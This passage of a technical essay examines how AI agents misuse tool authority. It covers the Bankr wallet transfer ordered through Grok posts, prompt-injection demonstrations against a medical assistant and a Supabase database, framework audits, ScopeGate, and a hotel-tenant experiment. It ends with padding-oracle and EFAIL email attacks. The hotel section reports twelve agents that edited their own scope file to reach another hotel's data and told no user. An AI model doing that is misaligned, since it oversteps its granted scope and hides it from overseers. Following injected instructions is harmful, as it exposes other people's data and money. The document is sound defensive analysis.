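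CryptoSlate says that owners already had the optional controls before the incident, but BeInCrypto says that Bankr introduced them afterward. Bankr's undated help page, *Protecting Your Account*, lists further limits that apply to a whole wallet.

| Safeguard | Position on 4 May | Likely effect on the transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Block on replies from Grok | Missing since the rewrite | Would have stopped it |
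| Switch that disables orders from X replies | Reports disagree | Would have stopped it if someone had used it |
| Restrictions on API keys | Reports disagree | None, because the order came through X |
| Default limit of $500 per payment and per day | Unknown | Would have stopped a payment of this size |
| List of permitted recipients for the wallet | Unknown; now off by default | Would have stopped it if someone had set it up |

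Grok's wallet sent more than $150,000 in one payment, so Bankr either introduced the $500 limits later or did not apply them to that wallet. The limits greatly reduce the possible loss but do not fix the underlying fault. An attacker who could still get orders published under Grok's name could take $500 a day until somebody noticed.

*Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) proposes checking payments against a mandate, a record, made in advance, of whom an agent may pay and how much. Nobody could widen the mandate by giving the wallet a membership token, because changing the limits requires a new registration. The check depends only on the recipient and the amount, not on how the attacker persuaded the agent. It would also catch honest errors. The paper's other example is an agent, Lobstar Wilde, that sent a stranger tokens worth about $450,000 by its operator's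 estimate, after the stranger had asked for about $320.

Someone has to write the mandate and choose the optional settings on Bankr's security page, but Grok's wallet had no administrator at xAI to do either. Asking the owner to confirm each payment also depends on having someone to ask. When Wang and colleagues had a simulated user approve only the actions that the task required, none of the five models caused harm. But for Grok's wallet, a confirmation request on X would have gone to the same chatbot, and the attacker could have tried to get a second post the same way as the first. CryptoSlate recommends approving payments somewhere other than where the assistant prepares them, which for this wallet would have required a person.

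Bankr's restored block also covers only one account. Other automated accounts on X may translate, summarise or repeat what strangers write, and Bankr creates a wallet for every account that interacts with it. A safer default would prevent a new wallet from spending until a person had claimed it and agreed to let posts serve as payment orders. Grok's wallet would then have stayed locked even after the rewrite removed the block.

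## Tool calls in which the model names the customer or the payee

Bankrbot used the account that posted the order to infer which wallet should pay. In many business systems, the model instead names the customer or payee in the tool call. A hotel assistant might request reservations by giving a hotel number, which identifies a tenant. A tenant is one customer of a shared service that must keep each customer's data separate. A payments assistant might change where a merchant's earnings go by giving a new account number, which identifies the payee.

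A developer can add three checks that run before such a call. The table shows each check applied to a call that would redirect a merchant's earnings to an attacker's account.

| Check | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Availability | May this agent use this tool? | Passes, because changing payout accounts is part of its job |
| Form | Do the arguments have the right names and types? | Passes, because the account number is well formed |
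| Per-call authorization | May this principal make this call with these values? | Fails, unless someone has approved the account |

Per-call authorization is the only check that depends on whose account is involved. Calls that read data need it, as do calls that make payments. Surapani and colleagues define a tool invocation that needs authorization as any request through a model that makes outside software read, write or send information.

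The security company Quarkslab built a deliberately flawed medical assistant to demonstrate the problem. Its tool took a patient number from the model and returned that patient's history, so a logged-in patient could read someone else's records by asking for them. Quarkslab then told the model to retrieve records only for the logged-in patient. This blocked the direct request, but an instruction hidden in an uploaded web page could still make the model retrieve another patient's records.

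Quarkslab suggested either having the tool check the patient number against the logged-in user, or removing the number from the tool's parameters and taking it from the login session. With the tool repaired, the hidden instruction failed even under the original, weaker instructions. The model dated from March 2024, so its behaviour is weak evidence about current models, but neither repair depends on the model. Both repairs give the same protection here because each patient may read only one record, but they differ when a user may read several.

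### What three frameworks check by default

Developers usually build agents with a framework, a library that passes the model's tool calls to the software that runs them. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) examined whether three frameworks check authorization for each tool call by default. The June 2026 audit covered LangChain with its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which connects agents to the payment company Stripe.

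Mellafe Zuvic read the public source code at fixed versions, so that others could check the same lines. The review checked whether ordinary code compares the actual values in the model's call with a policy before the call is executed. This comparison also had to fail closed, meaning that it refuses the call if anything goes wrong.

LangChain, LangGraph and LlamaIndex had no such check by default. LangChain looks up the tool by the name in the model's output and runs it with the model's input, usually after checking the input's form. LangGraph works similarly. A developer can attach functions that run whenever the agent uses a tool, but these are meant for observing calls and cannot be relied on to stop them. LlamaIndex also looks up the tool by name and passes on the model's values. If the tool does not exist, LlamaIndex reports this to the model but does not treat it as a security problem.

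The Stripe toolkit lets a developer choose which actions an agent may take, and a restricted Stripe key limits which parts of the account the agent can use. Within those limits, the toolkit forwards the amount, customer and payment reference as the model wrote them.

Mellafe Zuvic gave LangChain a fixed tool call of the kind a deceived model might write, and LangChain changed the payout account in a simulated merchant system to the attacker's. A companion demonstration produced the same result in LlamaIndex.

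The claims are narrow. Mellafe Zuvic attacked no live service, reported no vulnerability to the public catalogue of software flaws, and did not claim to have invented per-call authorization. The frameworks leave that check to the developer, so a product does not have this flaw if its developer has added one. The audit did not cover the server that Stripe itself operates.

LangChain lets developers keep tenant numbers out of the model's control. Its *How to pass run time values to tools* warns that letting the model control a user ID "may lead to a security risk". A developer can mark such an argument, and according to LangChain's *InjectedToolArg*, the library then leaves it out of the tool description sent to the model. In the guide's example, the application writes the real user's ID into each call just before the tool runs, replacing any value the model supplied. The developer still has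 to recognise which arguments need this treatment. This method is less useful for payees, because a model that processes invoices may have to read the payee from the invoice.

### A gate with five stages

Mellafe Zuvic's remedy is ScopeGate, an ordinary program between the model and the tools. It checks each proposed call in five stages and allows or refuses it.

1. **Scope.** The operator's policy must list the tool, so ScopeGate refuses a misspelled or newly discovered one.
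2. **Authorization.** If the operator has restricted an argument, its value must be on the approved list. The attacker's payout account fails here.
3. **Money ceiling.** The amount must be a finite number between zero and the operator's limit.
4. **Idempotency.** An idempotency key is an identifier that lets a payment service recognise a repeated request and avoid paying twice. If the policy requires one, the application must have supplied it.
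5. **Default deny.** ScopeGate allows the call only if it passes every stage, and treats any error as a refusal.

The money stage shows why the exact form of a check matters. A simple version would refuse a payment if

amount > ceiling.

Computers have a special value called NaN, or "not a number", for results such as zero divided by zero, and every ordering comparison with NaN is false. The simple version would therefore let NaN through, and an early prototype of ScopeGate had this kind of error. The current version allows a payment only if

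0 ≤ amount ≤ ceiling

is true, which it never is for NaN.

The approved lists and limits must come from people or systems that the model cannot influence. Mellafe Zuvic extends this rule to when the policy is first written. If a model helped to write the list of payees, an injection could make the model add the attacker's account, and ScopeGate would later approve payments to it.

ScopeGate allowed none of 48 prepared unauthorized calls, including calls with invisible characters, look-alike letters, wrong data types and strange amounts. In a separate test, a language model attacked ScopeGate for 40 rounds and received the reason for each refusal. The model produced 29 unauthorized calls, and ScopeGate refused them all. Of the other 11 attempts, nine were malformed and two were legitimate calls that ScopeGate allowed. In simulated payment conversations, three models each attempted an unauthorized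 payout in all ten trials, and ScopeGate refused every one.

These results are encouraging, but the same person wrote the gate and the 48 calls, and the adaptive test used one attacking model and a small budget. ScopeGate also allowed all ten legitimate calls in a control test, but ten are too few to estimate how often it would refuse legitimate calls in a real business. A gate that wrongly refused one in four would still pass that test about 6 per cent of the time.

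The published algorithm leaves some work to the operator. It checks each argument separately, so an approved customer and an approved payment reference would pass even if the payment belonged to someone else. The ceiling applies to one call at a time, so an agent could make many payments just below it. Most importantly, the algorithm uses no information about the session except the idempotency key, so an assistant that serves many customers would need a separate policy for each, and trusted software would have to select the right one.

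### Asking a person to approve the payment

ScopeGate suits a company with a stable list of suppliers, but a company that pays many new people would have to update its list constantly. Stripe relies more on human reviewers.

Stripe's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* describes the server that the audit left out, as it stood in November 2026. When an agent works under a person's login, Stripe requires that person to confirm refunds, outgoing payments and some other movements of money. The requirement depends on the action as well as the tool, because one general tool creates refunds and makes many changes that need no confirmation.

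An agent can instead have its own key, which Stripe labels as an agent key. The server was due to stop accepting other kinds of key in December 2026. Stripe's *API keys* says that agent keys carry the same permissions as other restricted keys, but approval rules apply to them automatically. By default, the rules cover refunds, payouts, outgoing payments and transfers, currency conversions and cancelled subscriptions, according to Stripe's *Set up two-party approvals*. An administrator can limit a rule by amount, by who is acting or by how often requests arrive, and can delete the default rules.

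The conditions Stripe describes do not include the recipient, so the reviewer has to notice a wrong account number. A reviewer would probably have stopped a transfer as odd as the one from Grok's wallet, but is less likely to catch a false invoice in a familiar supplier's name, because they may know the supplier's name but not its account number.

An approval also has to apply to the values the reviewer saw. The monitor in *The Claws in Plain Sight* (2026) ties a confirmation to a cryptographic fingerprint of the whole call, so changing any argument cancels the confirmation. When an agent uses an agent-tagged key, Stripe completes the approved action itself, so the agent cannot change it. When the agent uses a person's login, Stripe gives it an approval token and the agent tries again. Stripe does not specify whether the token is valid only for the original values.

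### An experiment with hotel numbers

A server can check a tenant number correctly and still return data from the wrong tenant. Baig and colleagues studied this using a hotel management service that their organization operates. Such services commonly keep a set E(p) of the tenants that a principal p may read. When a request names tenant t, the server returns that tenant's data if t is in E(p).

This works well when an ordinary program chooses t, because an attacker would have to change the program or steal a credential to influence the choice. When a stochastic deputy such as a language model chooses, a successful injection could reach

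Reachable(p) = ⋃ Rows(t), taken over every t in E(p).

An attacker who controls the model's choices can reach all the data in every tenant the principal is allowed to read, even if the principal is working in only one.

In the experiment, the principal could read three hotels and was working in one. Baig and colleagues compared three arrangements, which they call arms:

- **Arm A:** The model supplies a hotel number, and the server checks that the principal may read that hotel.
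- **Arm B:** The tool has no field for a hotel number, and the server takes the hotel from the session.
- **Arm C:** The tool is the same as in arm A, but the model also has an instruction never to retrieve another hotel's data.

The experiment consisted of 373 trials with eight model configurations. Some trials used an ordinary business request to compare the hotel with another. Others used an injection, either in a message disguised as a system directive or in a guest's note. A trial counted as a leak if the server's log recorded a tool returning data from a hotel other than the one in use.

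| Leaks | Arm A | Arm B | Arm C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison request | 26 of 41 | 12 of 56 | 0 of 33 |
| Injection | 46 of 132 | 0 of 54 | 0 of 54 |

The remaining three trials were controls with neither, and none leaked.

In 26 of the 41 trials in arm A, agents responded to the comparison request by asking for the other hotel's data, and the server supplied it every time. The check worked as designed, because the other hotel was in E(p). The server had no rule about which hotel the task concerned. In the other 15 trials, three versions of GPT-5.6 declined to ask. A different mix of models would therefore have changed how often agents asked, but the server would still have approved every attempt.

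In arm B, the model could ask for reservations and set the maximum number of results, but the tool had no field for naming a hotel, so even an attacker with complete control of the model's output could not write a valid call for a different one. At least 24 of the 56 agents tried to reach the other hotel, and the tool never accepted a call that named it. The true number may be higher, because some connections gave agents no way to express an attempt, so it could not be logged.

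The absence of injection leaks in arms B and C is weaker evidence than it appears, because Baig and colleagues ran those trials only with Claude and GPT-5.6, which also resisted every injection in arm A. Older GPT and Gemini configurations, which produced 45 of the 46 injection leaks, were not tested with injections in arms B and C. The case for arm B therefore rests on the tool's definition, which gives the model no way to name another hotel.

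The instruction in arm C seemed to help with comparison requests. Claude leaked in 18 of 18 trials without it and in none of 18 with it. The other 15 trials with the instruction used GPT-5.6, which had declined even without it. However, Baig and colleagues calculate that the 33 trials are consistent with a true leak rate of up to about 10 per cent. The protection would also disappear if someone removed the instruction.

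### How twelve agents changed their own scope

The 12 leaks in arm B happened outside the tool's definition. The experiment kept the name of the session's hotel in an unprotected file, and some agents could run commands and write files on the same machine. Twelve agents used this access to switch the session to the other hotel, then called the tool again. Seven overwrote their original file and five created a new one. None disclosed this in its answer to the user.

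These leaks occurred in 11 of 13 trials with Gemini 3.1 Pro and 1 of 13 with GPT-5.4-mini. The remaining 30 trials had none, so 12 of 56 is not a rate to expect from agents in general. Baig and colleagues first suspected that access to the machine explained the difference, but Claude didn't leak in any of 15 trials with only the hotel tools or 15 with file and command access as well. An agent needs write access to change the file, but it won't necessarily change the file when it has that access.

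The first detector looked for sessions that used a file in an unexpected location. It found five of the 12 cases and missed the seven in which the agent had edited the original file. A second detector checked which hotel was in effect and found all 12.

The remedy is to put the scope in a digitally signed token. An agent may be able to change the token's text, but it cannot produce a valid signature without the identity provider's private key. The production server rejected seven kinds of unacceptable credential, including an unsigned token and one whose list of hotels had been expanded after signing. Baig and colleagues did not test the whole path with a valid live token, so these results show only that the server rejects bad credentials.

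A signature would not prevent an agent from substituting a token copied from another session, because the copy would still have a valid signature. Some agents in the experiment used the file from a neighbouring trial, and the log recorded their calls under that trial. The system must therefore also keep one agent from reading another's token, or tie each token to the session that received it.

Data can also cross between hotels even when the agent does nothing wrong. Suppose a tool retrieves one hotel's reservations and looks up each guest in a registry that several hotels share. If the software filters the reservations by hotel but not the registry, it may return guest details that another hotel entered. In the production database, 15.72 per cent of rows in the most affected relationship between tables crossed between tenants. The filter therefore has to cover every table in the query.

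### An operator entitled to 40 hotels

Suppose an operator manages 40 hotels for different owners, and each hotel has 5,000 reservations. The operator asks an agent to prepare a report for the owner of hotel 7. The report needs 5,000 reservations, but under the arrangement in arm A the agent can reach

40 × 5,000 = 200,000.

A guest's note at hotel 7 contains an instruction to include the reservations from hotel 23. If the model follows it, the server returns the data because hotel 23 is in the operator's set. The check is still useful because the server would refuse a request for hotel 41, which the operator does not manage.

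The operator is allowed to read the data for all 40 hotels, so nothing improper has happened if the operator asked for it. The same is true of the comparison requests in arm A. A person who is allowed to read the data for three hotels and really wants to compare them should get an answer. Calling that answer a leak assumes that the session was meant to cover only one hotel.

But if the request came from the guest's note, the agent used the operator's authority on behalf of a guest who had none. Siu and colleagues' formal definition would not cover this case, because it is based only on the logged-in user, who is allowed to read hotel 23's data. The server cannot distinguish the two cases either, because it receives the same call in both. Little harm follows if only the operator reads the result, but if the agent puts hotel 23's reservations in the report, hotel 7's owner receives data about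 another owner's guests.

The solution is to give the session access to fewer hotels than the operator has. The operator would choose hotel 7 in the application before the agent starts, and the server would issue a signed token for that hotel alone. The agent could then reach only that hotel's 5,000 reservations. To compare all 40 hotels, the operator could start a wider session or use a tool that returns only totals.

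Baig and colleagues' design does not necessarily go this far. Its formal goal is to limit the agent to what the principal may read, which they acknowledge may cover more than the one tenant meant for a session. If a tool has to work on one of several hotels, the design adds an earlier tool for selecting the hotel, and the server checks that the selection is in E(p). A model that controls the selection could still choose hotel 23, using two calls instead of one. To confine the agent to hotel 7, the operator has to make the selection outside the model.

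The same idea appears in broader recommendations. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) advises developers to limit an agent's permissions to its current task and to require explicit authorization for anything wider. *Beyond OAuth* (2026) criticises OAuth, the usual web standard for granting access, because it lets a bank ask a customer only whether an agent may make transfers in general, even when the customer has requested one specific transfer. It proposes that the request itself should authorize only the operations needed to carry it out, and that no permission should remain afterwards.

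Companies have not usually managed employees' permissions this closely. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) attributes this to the impractical amount of work needed to reissue an employee's permissions for every task. An agent receives its task as text, so software could calculate the permissions when it assigns the work. If the calculation is too strict, the agent may be unable to finish. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) describes the opposite risk, that a broad grant helps the agent complete its task but leaves unneeded authority available to an injected instruction.

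It is also unclear what should translate the task into permissions. *ToolFence* (2026) uses a separate language model that receives the user's request and the tool definitions but no untrusted documents. This removes the most obvious route for an injection, but it breaks Mellafe Zuvic's rule that no part of the policy may come from a model's output. The operator of 40 hotels can avoid the problem by choosing from a menu. A request to pay whatever this month's invoices require is harder, because the user has not named the payees and the invoices are untrusted.

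### Shared service credentials

To authorize each call, the server must also be able to identify the principal. Many systems lose this information because the software that runs the tools connects to the database or other service with one credential for everyone. *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile* (Huang, Dai and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem in Model Context Protocol servers. The service behind such a server can identify only the server, not the agent or person that prompted the call.

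Huang and colleagues found three common arrangements. Some servers do not check authorization. Others obtain permission once and reuse it for every later caller. A smaller number tie the permission to a particular caller and require a new authorization when someone else connects. Of 6,137 servers, 2,846 (46.4 per cent) had missing, cached or reused authorization. Some of these probably run on one person's computer for that person's own use, where reuse is less dangerous. The risk is much more serious if other people or programs can reach the server, because they can use its access without stealing the credential.

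*AI Identity* (2026) describes a related weakness in these servers. An agent that has authenticated can use every tool, and every tool runs with the server's authority, so a tool meant for harmless requests may be able to reach sensitive data. The credentials in use also make it harder to separate users. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source servers, in which 53 per cent relied on fixed keys or personal access tokens and only 8.5 per cent used OAuth. A fixed key may belong to one person, but it does not distinguish between several people using the same server.

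If the tool server uses a shared database account that can read every hotel on the service, the database will not limit the hotel operator's queries to its own 40 hotels, so that limit depends entirely on the server's code. Baig and colleagues report that their production system worked this way when they measured it. One software module added the hotel filter to each query, but the database account could read every row of every table, so any code that bypassed the module could read every tenant's data.

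They tested a stronger arrangement on a local copy of the system, in which the account could read only filtered views of the data and querying the underlying tables produced an error. This arrangement was also faster for principals with many hotels. They had not installed it in production because it requires changes to the main database, which need separate approval.

A database can enforce its rules while an assistant still has access to everything in it. *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database* (Willison, 2025) discusses a scenario from the security company General Analysis in which a developer asks a coding assistant to list support tickets, one of which contains hostile instructions. The assistant connects to the developer's database, hosted by Supabase, through a service role that bypasses row-level security, the database feature that limits which rows a user may read.

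Supabase replied that no customer had reported a data leak through its Model Context Protocol server and that the server did not bypass row-level security, although it might operate with higher privileges. Both accounts can be true because the database applies row-level security to ordinary users but exempts the service role, so the assistant can read every row without breaking any rule. The developer could prevent this by connecting the assistant through a role that is subject to row-level security and can read only the support tickets.

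## Servers and mail programs that decrypted for attackers

The tool servers in the previous section could return whole records to the wrong person, but a decryption oracle can reveal much less at a time. Some web servers, for example, reported only whether a decrypted message had correct padding. Vaudenay's *Security Flaws Induced by CBC Padding* showed in 2002 that an attacker could decrypt a message using these reports alone. Daniel Bleichenbacher had published a similar attack on public-key encryption in 1998, but Vaudenay's works on symmetric encryption, in which the sender and receiver share one secret key.

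### Blocks, chaining and padding

A block cipher encrypts data in blocks of a fixed size. The blocks are 16 bytes in AES, the usual cipher today, and 8 bytes in many older ciphers. A byte has eight bits, so it can take 256 values.

If the sender encrypted each block separately, identical blocks would produce identical output, and an eavesdropper could see the repetition. Cipher block chaining (CBC) avoids this by combining each block of the message with the previous block of encrypted text before encrypting it. The combining operation, exclusive or (⊕), compares two strings bit by bit and gives 1 where they differ and 0 where they agree, so applying it twice with the same string restores the original.

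Let Pᵢ be a block of the message, Cᵢ the same block after encryption, and E and D the cipher's encryption and decryption under the secret key. Then

Cᵢ = E(Pᵢ ⊕ Cᵢ₋₁)

and the receiver recovers the message with

Pᵢ = D(Cᵢ) ⊕ Cᵢ₋₁.

For the first block, a starting value takes the place of the missing Cᵢ₋₁.

The weakness is in the second equation. An attacker can change the block Cᵢ₋₁ as it travels over the network. If the attacker flips one of its bits, the same bit flips in Pᵢ when the receiver decrypts the message, though the preceding block, Pᵢ₋₁, turns into nonsense. The attacker needs neither the key nor any knowledge of Pᵢ. Cryptographers call encryption malleable if someone without the key can make predictable changes like this.

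Messages rarely fill a whole number of blocks, so the sender adds padding. In the scheme that Vaudenay studied, the value of each padding byte is the number of bytes added. A final block with 13 bytes of text gets three more bytes, each with the value 3. After decrypting, the receiver reads the last byte, checks that this many bytes at the end have the same value, and removes them. If the check fails, the receiver has to handle the error, and an outsider may be able to see how it responds.

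### Recovering a byte from yes-or-no answers

Suppose an attacker has copied an encrypted message from the network and wants to read block Pᵢ. The attacker sends the server a made-up block R followed by the real block Cᵢ. The server computes D(Cᵢ) ⊕ R and reports whether the result ends in valid padding.

A scrambled block is most likely to pass this check by ending in a single byte with the value 1. The attacker therefore tries different values for the last byte of R until the server accepts one. At that point,

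last byte of D(Cᵢ) = last byte of R ⊕ 1.

Combining this byte with the last byte of the real Cᵢ₋₁ gives the last byte of the message. For example, if the server accepts the value 168, the last byte of D(Cᵢ) is 168 ⊕ 1 = 169. If the real Cᵢ₋₁ ends in 200, the message byte is 169 ⊕ 200 = 97, the code for the letter "a". Occasionally the server accepts a block because it happens to end in a longer padding, such as two bytes with the value 2, but the attacker can detect this with a few more queries.

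The attacker can now choose R so that the last byte of the result is 2, and look for the value that makes the byte before it 2 as well. The same method works for each earlier byte in the block, and then for the other blocks.

The attack does not break the cipher, and the key stays on the server. In Karp's terms, the server is a confused deputy because the attacker designates the block and the server uses its own key on it. It is also a decryption oracle, although it never shows anyone a decrypted message.

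### The cost, and the least it could be

An attacker who tries the 256 values of a byte in turn finds the right one after about 128 attempts on average. A 16-byte block therefore takes about

16 × 128 = 2,048 queries.

Trying every key of 128 bits could take up to 2¹²⁸ attempts.

A block of 128 unknown bits has 2¹²⁸ possible contents, and k yes-or-no answers can distinguish at most 2ᵏ possibilities. The attacker therefore needs at least 128 answers to be able to identify any block. Vaudenay's method uses 16 times as many on average, because most of its answers are "no" and rule out only one possible value of a byte.

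An attacker needs fewer queries when the two possible answers to each query are closer to equally likely. In *Side-Channel Attacks on Symmetric Encryption Schemes*, Black and Urtubia (2002) used binary search to find the length of the padding, changing one byte per query. A 16-byte block has 16 possible padding lengths, so four answers are enough, which is also the minimum if all lengths are equally likely.

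Yau, Paterson and Mitchell, in *Padding Oracle Attacks on CBC-mode Encryption with Secret and Random IVs*, came close to the minimum number of queries for the message itself. They studied a different padding scheme and assumed that the attacker had collected other encrypted messages of various lengths. With suitable lengths, the attacker could test one bit at a time and recover 63 bits of a 64-bit block with 63 queries, not counting those needed to measure the collected messages. If the lengths were whole numbers of bytes, the attacker had to guess eight bits together, and recovering 56 bits took about 900 queries.

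The minimum of 128 queries applies only to yes-or-no answers. An answer with m possible values can reveal up to log₂ m bits. Black and Urtubia imagined a relay that decrypts messages and encrypts them again in a form that reveals their exact length. Each answer then shows the position of a bit, and an attacker could recover a random 128-bit block with about 64 queries on average. A single answer may be enough if it can contain a whole page of text.

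### Hiding the error

In practice, these attacks depend first on how many guesses the server will answer. In TLS, the protocol that protects web traffic, a padding error ended the session, so an attacker had one guess, with a 1 in 256 chance of learning the last byte of a block. WTLS, a version for mobile phones, sent padding errors as unencrypted warnings and usually kept the session open, because starting a new one was demanding for a phone. Ending the session did not stop every attack. Yau and colleagues report that other researchers extended Vaudenay's ideas to extract email passwords from an implementation of SSL, the predecessor of TLS.

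The simplest repair is to return the same error for every failure. TLS 1.0 used one error code for bad padding and another for a message that failed its authenticity check. SSL 3.0 used the same code for both, so an attacker could not tell from the code which failure had occurred. Vaudenay called it "debatable" whether an attacker could still tell them apart by other means.

A server can also reveal bad padding through timing, because it may reply slightly sooner when it stops at the padding error than when it goes on to check authenticity. Making the server do the same amount of work in both cases would close this channel. But *Content-Type* (Ising, Poddebniak and colleagues, 2023) cites Lucky Thirteen, a 2013 timing attack on TLS, as evidence that subtle timing differences can survive even in software whose programmers had tried to remove them.

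These repairs kept failing because the server still decrypted the altered message, and its later behaviour could depend on the result. Some receivers that use IPsec, a protocol for protecting network connections, discard a badly padded message and log the error. Vaudenay thought an attacker could learn whether the padding was valid from either the receiver's silence or the reaction of whoever read the log. To hide this completely, programmers would have to find every such difference in behaviour, and the next change to the software might add another.

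Changing the encryption or the padding had similar problems. Vaudenay found a similar attack on messages encrypted twice with CBC. One proposed replacement for CBC came with a proof of security, but the proof did not consider an attacker who could see how the server reacted to padding. Such an attacker could recover part of the secret key, a worse outcome than under ordinary CBC. Black and Urtubia designed a padding scheme in which every possible block is valid, so there is no padding error to report, but their imaginary relay defeated that scheme too.

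### Rejecting altered messages before decrypting them

Black and Urtubia concluded that designers should take away the attacker's ability to alter messages instead of removing oracles one at a time. Authenticated encryption does this by adding a tag, a short value that only someone with the secret key can compute. In the arrangement they describe, the sender computes the tag from the encrypted text, and the receiver checks it before decrypting. If the text has changed, the check fails and the receiver rejects the message. The attacker gets the same answer for every altered message, so the answer reveals nothing about the contents.

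The order in which a receiver handles the padding and the authentication code matters. In TLS 1.0, the sender computed the code before adding the padding, so the server had to process the padding first. A receiver can create the same problem in a better-designed protocol by removing the padding before it checks the code.

Vaudenay at first thought authentication was excessive for this purpose and considered a simpler alternative, a checksum without a key inside the encrypted message. David Wagner then found an attack on it. An attacker who can get the sender to add text of the attacker's choice after a secret can cut the encrypted message short and learn from the receiver's response whether a guess at the secret was right. Vaudenay then recommended authenticated encryption instead.

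| Repair | What it closes | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| One error message for all failures | Differences in the wording | Timing and later behaviour |
| Constant timing | Differences in how long the checks take | Other behaviour that depends on the decrypted text |
| Authenticated encryption, checked first | Queries that use altered messages | Unaltered messages that an attacker sends again |

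The last entry became important in email.

### EFAIL and the mail program that loads a picture

S/MIME and OpenPGP are the two main standards for end-to-end encryption of email, in which only the correspondents hold the keys, so mail servers cannot read the messages. S/MIME is often used by companies and governments, and OpenPGP by journalists and activists. Both relied on malleable encryption, but a padding attack seemed impractical because nobody would open thousands of strange emails and tell the attacker what happened to each.

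*Efail* (Poddebniak, Dresen and colleagues, 2018) described an attack that required the victim to open only one email. It assumed that the attacker already had copies of encrypted emails, perhaps years old and perhaps from a compromised mail server. That is a demanding assumption, but end-to-end encryption is meant to protect against exactly this attacker. The attacker puts an old encrypted message inside a new email and sends it to one of the original correspondents, whose mail program has the key.

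In the first version of the attack, the attacker alters the encrypted text. Encrypted emails begin with standard headers, so the attacker knows some of the message in advance. Because of the equation for Pᵢ, they can turn a known block into a block of their choice by changing Cᵢ₋₁. The attacker uses this to insert formatting code that makes the mail program request a picture from the attacker's server. The picture's web address includes the decrypted text, so the request sends the message to the attacker.

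In the second version, which the researchers call direct exfiltration, the attacker leaves the encrypted text unchanged and places it between unencrypted parts of the new email. A vulnerable mail program decrypts the middle part, joins all the parts into one page and treats the private text as part of a web address in the attacker's portion.

The researchers found channels for extracting text in 23 of 35 mail programs with S/MIME and 10 of 28 with OpenPGP. Their website, EFAIL, gives 25 of 35 for S/MIME, but both the paper's draft and its published abstract give 23. Direct exfiltration worked in five of the 48 programs tested. Apple's programs for computers and phones loaded external pictures automatically, so opening the email was enough to leak the text. Others needed the user to do something more, such as click in the message.

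OpenPGP resisted the first version of the attack better, partly because it compresses messages, which makes the known text harder to locate, and partly because it has an optional code for detecting changes. Several programs detected a change and warned the user, but still displayed the altered message. The warning was little use because displaying the message could already have sent its contents to the attacker.

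Authenticated encryption would stop the first version if the program refused to display a message that failed the check. It would not stop the second, because Poddebniak and colleagues left the encrypted text unchanged, so its tag would still be valid. The mail program could confirm from the tag that the text was genuine, but not that it belonged in this email.

### A reply that contained someone else's message

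A mail program can disclose a message without loading anything from the web. Most programs quote the original email when the user replies, and Müller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2019) used this feature in *Re: What's Up Johnny?*.

Eve, an attacker, has a copy of an encrypted message to Johnny. She sends him an email that asks about his work and includes the encrypted message as an additional part. Johnny's mail program decrypts that part automatically, but Eve's formatting hides it, so he sees only her question. His reply quotes the whole email, including the hidden decrypted text. Encrypting the reply would not help, because Johnny's program would encrypt it for Eve. One reply could disclose hundreds of old messages. Eve could target the original sender just as easily, because mail programs usually encrypt a message for both sender and recipient.

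Earlier researchers had described simpler attacks, in which the user could see the old message. Mail developers generally accepted the risk because they assumed Johnny would notice a letter that was plainly not from Eve. Hiding the text removes that protection. There is also no obvious way to teach users to avoid the attack, since replying to a stranger's polite question is a normal use of email.

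In the paper's main results, 17 of 19 programs with OpenPGP and 21 of 22 with S/MIME were vulnerable to at least one attack. These totals include attacks that trick a user into digitally signing hidden text, so they overstate the problem with decryption. Decryption attacks alone worked on 13 of the 24 programs studied. In seven of them, including Apple Mail and Thunderbird, the researchers could hide the private text completely. In the other six, they could only make it easy to overlook, for instance by placing it far below the visible message.

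### Why more complete programs were easier to misuse

Many of the programs that resisted the decryption attack did so because they could not decrypt a message that was only one part of a larger email. Developers told Müller and colleagues that they had written no code for partly encrypted emails because they had not considered them, and that this was not originally a security measure. The researchers concluded that programs with more features and better compatibility, which had taken more work to build, were more likely to become decryption oracles.

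This explanation comes from conversations with developers, not from counting features or testing for a correlation. A large program is not necessarily at risk. Microsoft Outlook has many features, but it shows only the first part of a multipart email and resisted the decryption attack. The relevant features are those that find encrypted text wherever it appears, decrypt it automatically and combine it with everything else.

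Ising and colleagues found the same pattern when they tested 19 mail programs with S/MIME for padding and other format oracles. Ten did not support emails with several encrypted parts, and most of the rest lacked another behaviour the attack required. The researchers did not consider this a reliable defence, because a developer might later add the missing feature without realising that its absence had blocked the attack.

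Only Apple's mail program for phones met all their conditions. It fetched and decrypted the parts of an email in the background and stopped fetching if one failed to decrypt. Someone watching the encrypted connection to the mail server could tell from the traffic pattern whether the program had stopped. The program did not check padding strictly enough for Vaudenay's attack, but the researchers could instead use its check for the empty line that separates an email's headers from its body. In a laboratory, they recovered a 16-byte block of ordinary characters in about 12 minutes using at least 224 emails, which is slow for reading a letter but practical for stealing a password-reset code.

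A fix for EFAIL created a padding oracle in a Google service that decrypted companies' S/MIME email on Google's servers. The fix returned unsigned messages to the sender, which provided the visible response that Vaudenay's attack requires. Ising and colleagues built a working attack and reported it in 2020. Google then stopped returning unsigned messages and marked them as suspicious instead, which also prevents their pictures from loading automatically.

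### Tying a message to its email

Müller and colleagues recommend that mail programs decrypt an email only if the entire email is a single encrypted part, and that replies quote only the first part of an email. After Thunderbird adopted the first rule for S/MIME in 2018, it could no longer decrypt messages from Gmail's S/MIME service, which attached signatures in a separate part. The rule also protects only the person whose program enforces it, so an attacker can send the same encrypted message to the other person in the original exchange.

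Schwenk, Brinkmann and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigation of Attacks on Email End-to-End Encryption*, attribute both direct exfiltration and the reply attacks to "context-unaware" decryption, in which a program with the right key decrypts a message in any email, whoever sent it and whatever surrounds it. They see no legitimate need for this. When a user forwards or replies to an encrypted message, the program decrypts it and encrypts the new email, so an honest user never has to move the old encrypted text into a new email.

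Their remedy is context binding, which ties encrypted data to the setting it was made for so that the receiver rejects it anywhere else. Many forms of authenticated encryption can also protect information that travels alongside the encrypted text. The sender's program describes the email in a standard form, including the sender, recipients, subject and arrangement of its parts, and includes that description when it computes the tag. The receiver's program computes the description again from the email that arrived. If Eve has put the message in an email of her own, the descriptions differ, the check fails and the program does not decrypt the message.

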